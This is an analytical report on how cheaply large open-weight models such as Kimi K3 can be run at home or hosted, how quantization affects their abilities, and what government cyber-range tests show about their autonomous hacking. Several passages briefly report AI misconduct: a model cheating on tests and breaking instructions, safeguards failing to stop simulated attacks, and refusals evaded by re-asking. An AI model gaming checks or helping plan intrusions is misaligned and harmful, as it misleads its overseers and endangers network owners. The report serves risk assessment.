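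Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so at 4.25 bits per parameter it reads about 55 GB for each token. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would mean reading 1,490 GB. The mixture-of-experts design therefore makes the model up to 27 times faster on the same memory, without reducing the amount of memory it needs. When Kimi K3's announcement pushed semiconductor shares down, Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, a Bloomberg report, told investors that customers would still need expensive memory because Moonshot had made computing more efficient with a far larger model.

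If a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters fits in a home computer's memory, it can run at a comfortable speed, even where a conventional model of that size would be very slow. The Mac Studio can read 1.2 TB per second from memory, which would allow up to 86 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 at 3.5 bits.

Real speeds can be far below the formula's limit. Sixteen GB300s can together read roughly 128 TB per second, enough for about 2,300 tokens per second with Kimi K3, but vLLM's engineers measured 118 for a single user. In such a set-up, the GPUs have to exchange partial results many times for each token, which takes time. The small helper model raised the speed to 370 by drafting several tokens that Kimi K3 then checks in one pass, reading the weights only once. Each pass yielded an average of 4.73 accepted tokens on coding tasks, against 2.61 for creative writing, where the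 next word is harder to guess.

Companies that host models save money by serving many customers at once. A GPU can read an expert's weights once and apply them to tokens from dozens of conversations. Someone who runs the model alone has to read the same weights for a single token, so the hardware costs that person much more per token than it does a busy host.

### Running a model from ordinary memory or disk

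The Mint opinion article *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argues that most consumers will not experience Kimi K3's full abilities even though its weights are public. That is true of people who expect it to respond as quickly as a commercial chatbot. More patient users can try offloading, which keeps some or all of the model in ordinary memory or on disk and fetches the weights as the processor needs them.

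Tiny Corp, a small hardware company, sells a $30,000 desktop computer for running the largest open models. It has four AMD graphics cards with 128 GB of memory between them, enough for about 8 per cent of Kimi K3. The rest of the model sits on sixteen solid-state drives, which the graphics cards read directly at up to 238 GB per second. Tiny Corp claims a speed of 40 tokens per second, but TechRadar notes that nobody outside the company has tested this.

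The formula gives reason to doubt the speed of 40 tokens per second. If all 55 GB per token came from the drives, the machine would generate about four tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second, the drives could supply only about 6 GB per token, so the graphics cards would already have to hold almost all the weights each token uses. TechRadar considers this achievable if the choice of experts is predictable enough, or if Tiny Corp used lower precision, a helper model, or some combination of these.

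A speed somewhat above four tokens per second is plausible without any such help. Kimi K3's model card gives the dimensions of its experts. If each expert consists of three matrices, as is usual, the sixteen chosen in each layer account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The other 55 billion are the same for every token, so software can keep them in the graphics cards' memory and fetch only the chosen experts from disk, about 26 GB per token. The limit is then about nine tokens per second.

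The measured speeds come from hobbyists with much cheaper equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber uses second-gen Optane memory sticks* describes a machine that runs Kimi K3 on a 40-core server processor without a GPU. Even the smallest compressed version of the model needs at least 610 GB. The builder used Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory that is slower than ordinary memory but, according to the builder, costs "a fraction" as much second-hand. The machine generated 0.85 tokens per second with 1-bit weights and 0.75 with 3-bit weights.

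If bandwidth had been the only limit, the 3-bit version should have been much slower than the 1-bit version, so the processor probably also limited the machine's speed. The builder had not yet tuned the software and planned to add GPUs. An earlier Optane machine reached about four tokens per second with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 2 bits, helped by an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card.

An even cheaper machine should work in principle. Each of the tinybox's drives holds 1 TB and delivers about 15 GB per second. Two of them in an ordinary desktop would hold Kimi K3 at its own precision and, by the formula, allow at most half a token per second. Someone who can get the software to work and doesn't mind the slow speed can therefore load one of the largest open models for a small fraction of $30,000.

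### What a slow machine still allows

The time for a job is the number of tokens divided by the speed. The table assumes that Kimi K3 writes every token itself.

| Machine | Tokens per second | 1,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optane machine (measured, 1-bit weights) | 0.85 | 20 minutes | 16 hours | 3.7 years |
| Tinybox (calculated, all weights from disk) | 4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 hours | 9.5 months |
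| Tinybox (maker's claim) | 40 | 25 seconds | 21 minutes | 29 days |
| Sixteen GB300s (measured) | 118 | 8.5 seconds | 7 minutes | 10 days |

A thousand tokens is a short answer, but Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and on a hard question the reasoning may be many times longer than the answer. The 50,000-token column is closer to what a hard question might take, and even the slowest machine in the table can generate that many tokens in less than a day. A slow home computer may therefore be enough for a person who needs only a few good answers, which is the case that worried Ord.

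Long agentic runs are much less practical on such a machine. AISI allowed runs of 100 million tokens in its tests of attacks on simulated networks. At 0.85 tokens per second, a run of that length would take about 3.7 years.

The real wait would probably be shorter, because the model doesn't write most of the tokens in an agentic run. At each step the software resends the whole history of the session, and a cache lets the machine skip processing the repeated part. Moonshot reports that more than 90 per cent of the input its service receives for coding work is already in the cache. AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro also suggests that most of the tokens aren't newly written, since about one cent per million tokens is far too low a price for new text. If only a tenth of the 100 million tokens took the full time, the run would last four and a half months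 on the Optane machine and about a month on a tinybox at four tokens per second.

A machine also processes input faster than it generates output. It can process thousands of input tokens together, and since they will collectively use nearly all the experts, it reads the whole model once for the entire batch. The tinybox's drives could read the model in about seven seconds. Long input documents therefore take less time to process than one would expect from the table, as long as the processors can keep up with the calculations.

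Failed attempts would add most to the delay. At the hypothetical success rate of one in twenty, an attacker needs twenty runs on average. At a month each, those runs would take more than a year and a half on one tinybox. The extra electricity may cost little, but a network can change a great deal in that time, and its owners have longer to notice the intruder. To finish sooner, the attacker has to buy more machines or use somebody else's.

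## Whether quantization keeps the dangerous abilities

Several of the cheaper ways to load a large open model, such as fitting Kimi K2.6 on a Mac Studio, depend on storing each parameter in fewer than 4 bits. These savings help an attacker only if the compressed model keeps the original's dangerous abilities.

On ordinary tasks, models usually lose almost no performance at 8 bits and little at 4. Losses at 3 bits range from slight to severe, and small models at 2 bits can barely use tools. Comparable measurements for hacking or weapons knowledge are hard to find, so the evidence on dangerous abilities is mostly indirect.

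### Rounding a block of weights

Most methods quantize a model one small block of weights at a time. In the common version, the software finds the smallest and largest weights in a block, divides the distance between them into equal steps and rounds every weight to the nearest one. With *b* bits it can number 2ᵇ levels, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the size of a step as

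*s* = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1).

The software then stores a short whole-number code for each weight, along with the block's step size and starting point. To run the model, it multiplies each code by the step size and adds the starting point.

Suppose a block contains the weights −0.60, −0.32, 0.17 and 0.90, which span a range of 1.50. 4-bit quantization divides that range into fifteen steps of 0.10, and 2-bit quantization divides it into only three steps of 0.50.

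| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight | Error | 2-bit code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| −0.32 | 3 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.17 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 0.90 | 0 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |

A layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds the products. If all four inputs are 1, the sum is 0.15 with the original weights, 0.20 with the 4-bit weights and 0.60 with the 2-bit weights. Real layers add thousands of products, so many of the errors cancel out.

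In a block of four, the step size and starting point would take more memory than the codes. Liu and colleagues therefore use blocks of 128 weights. But a larger block is more likely to contain an extreme value, which makes the steps larger for all the other weights. If the last weight in the example were 9.0 instead of 0.90, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.64, which is larger than the 2-bit step in the table.

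Kimi K3's MXFP4 format stores a scale for each block but no starting point. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) gives the format's range before scaling as roughly −6 to 6. The levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. They are closer together near zero, which gives more precision where most weights lie.

### How better methods limit the damage

Simple rounding treats all weights as equally important. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared it with several more careful methods on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits, simple rounding lowered the model's average score on six reasoning tests from 72.5 to 61.2. With two widely used alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, the model scored 73.2 and 71.6, also at 4 bits.

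AWQ first runs sample text through the model to find the weights that usually multiply large inputs. It then enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs to match, so that rounding distorts the weights less.

GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. In the 2-bit example, rounding −0.32 to −0.10 adds 0.22 to the sum. If the third weight, which comes next, always receives the same input, GPTQ can subtract 0.22 from it, changing it from 0.17 to −0.05, and then round it to −0.10. The block now gives 0.10, much closer to the correct 0.15 than the earlier 0.60, even though the third weight has moved further from its original value.

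Developers can also keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Attention layers are sometimes sensitive, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026). *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 that keeps its attention layers at 16 bits, along with the shared experts, which process every token. Only the experts that the model chooses between are at 4 bits, but they contain most of the parameters, so the file is still much smaller.

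Another approach is to adapt the model to rounding during training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek did this for the experts in its V4 models after pre-training. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight but runs the model with a version rounded to 4 bits. It uses the model's errors to correct the precise copy, where small changes can accumulate until they change the rounded value. Moonshot also adapted Kimi K3 to rounding during training. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* describes a way to do the main multiplications of training in 4-bit numbers too, with some values rounded up or down at random so that the errors tend to average out.

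People who download Kimi K3 therefore get the abilities that Moonshot advertised, unless they compress it further. Most would have to do that with methods like GPTQ and AWQ, because few could afford to retrain the model.

Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them with less precision. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output, which produces a new model with abilities of its own.

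### Short questions and long reasoning

Quantization does little harm to a model's ability to answer short factual questions. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Moonshot's 4-bit release of the trillion-parameter model scored 89.62 per cent, and a copy converted to MXFP4 by simple rounding scored 89.05. Since both versions use 4-bit weights, the comparison doesn't measure how much the model would lose by going from 16 bits to 4.

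Lian and colleagues separate reasoning from general tests of language, common sense and knowledge. The table gives their average scores for two models.

| Model and method | Reasoning: 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | General: 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 72.5 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
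| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | 74.8 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 68.7 |

The evaluation used at most 100 questions from each test, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The smaller model's decline under 3-bit AWQ quantization is far too large to be chance. It solved 6 of 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition, down from 23 at 16 bits, but lost only about three points on the general tests, so someone who ran only general tests could easily miss the damage.

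The larger model, which has 30 billion parameters, lost almost no reasoning performance when quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. This is encouraging for people who want to compress the biggest open models, but the result may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the best method, 4-bit weights lowered the smallest model's average score by 1.4 points, while 3-bit weights lowered it by 11 to 17 points, depending on the method. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on primary-school arithmetic. Most of the models had learnt to reason by distillation, and quantization harmed them less than it harmed QwQ-32B, which had learnt by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers.

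Quantized models may also reason longer before they answer. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-parameter model used 4 to 14 per cent more reasoning tokens at 4 bits with the careful methods, and 19 to 60 per cent more at 3 bits. The 4-billion-parameter model used almost four times as many with 3-bit AWQ. Liu and colleagues had seen longer answers only with aggressive quantization, particularly of small models, so the effect at 4 bits is probably modest. The extra reasoning doesn't seem to help, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) suggests that it causes some of the additional mistakes.

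The added length matters most on slow machines. The Optane machine runs at 0.75 tokens per second with 3-bit weights, so 50,000 tokens take about eighteen and a half hours. If Kimi K3 became as wordy at 3 bits as the 30-billion-parameter model did, the same answer would take 22 to 30 hours.

### Long inputs

Agents have to keep track of long histories, which is harder than answering a short question. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. The 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7, and BNB-nf4, the default in some popular software, by 6.9.

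Results for individual models vary widely around these averages. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual test of finding facts in long texts. The similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. An attacker can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another, but can try several methods and keep the best version.

### Small errors over many steps

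If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and quantization lowers the model's reliability from 99.5 to 99 per cent per step. The chance of success falls from about 37 per cent (0.995²⁰⁰) to about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). A test of single steps would show a loss of half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in most of these studies.

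An attacker who can retry would need about 7.5 attempts on average to succeed with the quantized model, instead of 2.7 with the unquantized one. Quantization can therefore lower the upfront cost of using a model but make each success more expensive.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. If it corrected half of them, the chances of success would be about 61 and 37 per cent. If it corrected nine in ten, they would be 90 and 82 per cent, and the quantized model would be nearly as useful as the original. But a model that misuses one of its tools may make the same mistake every time, so repeated attempts wouldn't help.

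*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which did not study quantization, found that errors build up in practice as tasks get longer. Eight of nine models were nearly perfect at a task that took two tool-using steps, but performance collapsed when the task grew to sixteen. Some of a quantized agent's failures will therefore come from the original model's limits.

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents recover from errors that quantization adds. They ran six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer-service tasks, which typically took 11 to 16 turns. Quantization didn't significantly change any of the final scores. But on telecoms tasks, the share of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls that were for tools it didn't have rose from 19.5 per cent at 16 bits to 38.3 per cent at 4 bits.

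Gemma's final score fell by only 1.3 points because the test allowed ten failed calls, and the model recovered from failures equally well at both precisions. When Jang and colleagues counted every run with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two precisions grew to 16.7 points. An intruder in a company's network may have similarly little room for error, since a failed command can alert the defenders, but someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail as often as they like.

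The damage varied between models. The two Qwen-3.6 models almost never called missing tools at 16 bits, and quantizing their weights to 4 bits hardly changed that. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding changes a model's decision mainly when two options were already close, so it makes existing weaknesses worse without adding many new ones. They didn't log the probabilities needed to confirm this. If they are right, quantization should do the most harm to abilities that a model has only just acquired, which probably include the newest dangerous ones.

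A better scaffold can make up for some of the loss. When Jang and colleagues had the scaffold remind Gemma of its available tools after a failed call and ask it to try again, Gemma's 4-bit score rose to 71.3, above the 66.7 it scored at 16 bits without the reminder.

Below 4 bits, the best evidence on agents comes from much smaller models. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) gave three models 67 tasks involving simulated weather tools, with most prompts in Polish. The strongest model, with 11 billion parameters, completed 54 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. Between 3 and 2 bits, the other two fell from 31 completed tasks to 10 and from 15 to 1. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model usually made up an answer immediately, while its pruned and distilled 7-billion-parameter relative tended to ramble for thousands of tokens.

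Prejzner's first results suggested that performance collapsed between 4 and 3 bits, but the apparent collapse came from a scoring flaw that marked some correctly rounded calculations as wrong. The corrected results suggest that 3 bits may be enough for short sequences of tool calls. They don't show that it is enough for hundreds of steps, since the longest tasks in the main set needed only six steps.

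Models trained to run at 4 bits can evidently handle long tasks. Moonshot claims that an earlier 4-bit model stays on task through 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, according to its data sheet, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Kimi K3 scored 42 against 40 for the best closed model in the comparison, according to the model card on Hugging Face. Moonshot ran that test itself, using tasks it had adapted to different hardware.

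### Tests of hazardous abilities

Measuring the effect directly would require giving one model the same hacking or weapons tests at several precisions, which none of the quantization studies described above did. The closest substitute is safety testing of models that developers released at 4 bits.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model in cyber skills. In 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20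 tasks on average.

CAISI ran these tests before Moonshot published the weights, but it probably used the same 4-bit version, since Moonshot had trained the model for that format. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes long simulated attacks in which the model kept track of passwords and several systems through repeated setbacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in that set. Kimi K3 made some progress on a harder set but had no confirmed successes.

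A model with 4-bit weights can therefore carry out long hacking tasks. These tests don't show whether a 16-bit Kimi K3 would be better at them, or how much of the ability would remain at 2 or 3 bits. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight family that includes a model with 4-bit experts, have the same limitation. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous work in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was on average less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, but the paper doesn't compare different precisions of gpt-oss.

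QuantTrio's published measure of rounding loss for Kimi K3 rises from 0.04 at 4 bits to 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits. It measures damage to the weights but not to the model's performance, which may worsen at a different rate.

Tests of dangerous knowledge are easier to run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with other models on WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. Kimi K3, which has 4-bit weights, scored 77 per cent, close to GLM-5.3's 78.2 per cent, while Beam scored 62.4 per cent. The report notes that the test doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also treats scores on the wider WMDP benchmark as a proxy, and warns that a low score doesn't prove a model has lost a dangerous ability.

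WMDP questions resemble those in MMLU, so a quantized model would probably do well on them even if it had become unreliable at long tasks. A high score would show that the model still knew the facts, but not that it could guide someone through months of laboratory work. If an attacker mainly needed facts, the collapse in competition mathematics would exaggerate the loss of dangerous abilities.

General benchmarks are most informative when a model fails them badly. A 2-bit model that can't use a weather tool is very unlikely to break into a company's network. But a good score on a general test is little evidence of how well a model will do on harder and longer tasks. The studies that compare precisions also only cover models of at most 72 billion parameters.

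Attackers who compress a model themselves face the same uncertainty. A hacker can test the compressed model on practice targets, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may not notice a mistake that rounding introduced into an otherwise convincing plan.

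## What long agentic runs cost, and what scaffolding adds

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It estimated that a hacking run that would take months on a slow home computer costs less than $50 on a hosting company's servers. Running costs seem to be little barrier at that price, though a run may fail, and the cheaper of the two open models made less progress.

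### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or working with cryptography. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years', and 8 someone with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

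The long test, called The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four parts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has up to 100 million tokens to complete the steps by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, averaged over ten runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking.

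| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per short task | Progress in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 | Further than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 | Step 11 on average |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

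The costs per short task come from two comparisons, one of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and one of DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5. Each covers only the tasks that both models solved every time. The two sets of tasks may differ, so $6.12 and $0.28 are not directly comparable. Both figures also leave out tasks that a model sometimes failed, where each success would cost more.

One GLM-5.2 run costs as much as 38 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If both models could complete an attack, DeepSeek would cost less per successful attack even with a success rate thirty times lower. But its lower price doesn't help if the attack includes a step it can't perform. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help with the planning, but probably much less with the missing skill.

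All these costs are estimates from advertised prices. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because it had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The $46 figure is therefore the estimated cost of attacking an unmonitored network. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, as DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task but AISI got past this by asking again.

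### Kimi K3 and the token limit

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then ran Kimi K3 on the same network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Only four publicly released models had done that before, all closed, and the two strongest succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

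The 100-million-token limit may have held Kimi K3 back. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, and the newest models kept improving at short tasks beyond 100 million. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run, so it can do each of them, and some of the other nine runs may have ended because the tokens ran out.

GLM-5.2's results suggest another explanation. Its progress stalled at about step 11, so more tokens would probably have helped it little, and many of Kimi K3's runs may have stalled in the same way at later steps. UK AISI and CAISI give no results for Kimi K3 with a higher token limit, which would test this. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs should expect to at least match the published score and perhaps beat it. But the limit can't explain the whole gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. On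 ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts

AISI and the security company Irregular measured the effect of higher limits on closed models in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They let models work for up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. In AISI's tests, every doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *T* is the token limit in millions, then roughly

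*S*(*T*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *a* is the success rate at one million tokens and *b* is the gain from each doubling.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling needs only 2 million extra tokens per attempt, but doubling again from 50 million needs another 50 million. Each equal gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last, so running costs rise quickly.

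An attacker could instead spend 50 million tokens on 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt at every task had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), far more often than the single long run. In practice the chance varies by task, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, so no number of short attempts would have solved them. Short attempts suit tasks that a model might finish quickly with some luck, but not tasks with many dependent steps, which need a long run.

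A long run also lets the model check its work, notice a mistake and try something else. Older models used long runs poorly because they lost track of what they had done or kept returning to a failed approach. Models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow. To help them do so, AISI used a tool that condensed the earlier part of a session so that more of it fitted into the model's context.

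In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measures the gain in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent closed model could succeed four times out of five at hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do the same at tasks that take about four hours. The July study limited its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, so its scores probably understate what a patient attacker could get from any of the models. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

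Longer runs are affordable for many individuals. AISI's runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges came close to $100 a run. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. At the estimated prices in the July study, a billion tokens would cost $460 with GLM-5.2 and about $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Several weeks of expert work might then cost a few thousand dollars, if the model could do it at all.

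AISI agrees with Ord that extra compute helps most where a model's work can be checked. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI had gpt-oss answer biology questions several times and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement. The result may not hold for other ways of using extra compute or for models newer than gpt-oss, which dates from 2025.

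### The cost of one success

With hosted inference, there is almost no entry cost, and the expected cost of one success is *r*/*p*, where *r* is the cost of a run and *p* is its chance of success. Irregular measures this by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

Suppose each $46 run of GLM-5.2 had a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack (the 10 per cent is an invented figure). An attacker would need ten runs on average, costing about $460. If the same attack took a human expert 20 hours, that would be $23 per hour of expert work.

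About 35 per cent of attackers who could pay for only ten runs would never succeed, though, so a more cautious attacker would set more money aside. The chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10 per cent, near-certainty of a success takes 29 runs, or about $1,330. When *p* is small, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/*p*, so near-certainty costs about three times as much as the average success.

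| Chance of success per run | Average runs per success | Average cost at $46 a run | Runs for a 95% chance | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $92 | 5 | $230 |
| 10% | 10 | $460 | 29 | $1,334 |
| 1% | 100 | $4,600 | 299 | $13,754 |
| 0% | – | – | – | – |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is too few runs to establish that it belongs in the 10 per cent row. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. If each run cost $46, the cost per success could be from about $100 to $18,000. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish what the runs cost.

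The token limit affects both *r* and *p*. With a very low limit, almost every run fails and each success is expensive. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls at first, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their results on difficult challenges. An attacker who can practise on similar targets could look for the limit with the lowest cost per success in the same way.

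When *p* is zero, paying for more attempts does not help. The clearest recent example involves closed models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better protection and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, at median costs of $168 and $429 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A customer with $50 to spend on the newest model therefore had a better chance of success than one with thousands of dollars to spend on GPT-5.6 Sol.

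These results have several limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody responded to the intrusions, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Repeated failures also can't prove that *p* is exactly zero, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success per run will fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

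*p* can also be zero for some targets even when the average success rate is not. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half. Its average is 10 per cent, but 29 runs against a randomly chosen company would produce at least one success only about half the time. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to get into one particular company, but a criminal who will take money from anyone can move on to another target.

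The formula also assumes that the target stays the same after each failure. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, calls such a target non-stateful. One example is a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. A company's live network is stateful because it keeps a record of what has happened and its owners may respond.

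If each failed run has a chance *d* of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 10 per cent and *d* at 20 per cent, that comes to about 36 per cent, and a larger budget can't raise it. The low costs in AISI's tests therefore apply best to work an attacker can do in private and to attacks on companies that don't notice intruders.

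### Later tests of open models

Newer open models have done better. Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular later gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It never completed the other ten, so their cost per success was still unknown and possibly infinite. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers the same evaluation and reports that the model also violated instructions in separate tests.

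Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek's open model on two simulated networks in the autumn. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, gives DeepSeek's score as 73 per cent of the objectives, compared with 81 per cent for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 goals and GPT-6 Sol reached 27. As in AISI's study, the cheaper model made less progress, but the gap was fairly small.

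In November, the Israeli company A Security published figures close to a cost per success. It gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate in practice web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and some realistic defences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Open models were not always cheaper, as GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads, so a complete search would cost more.

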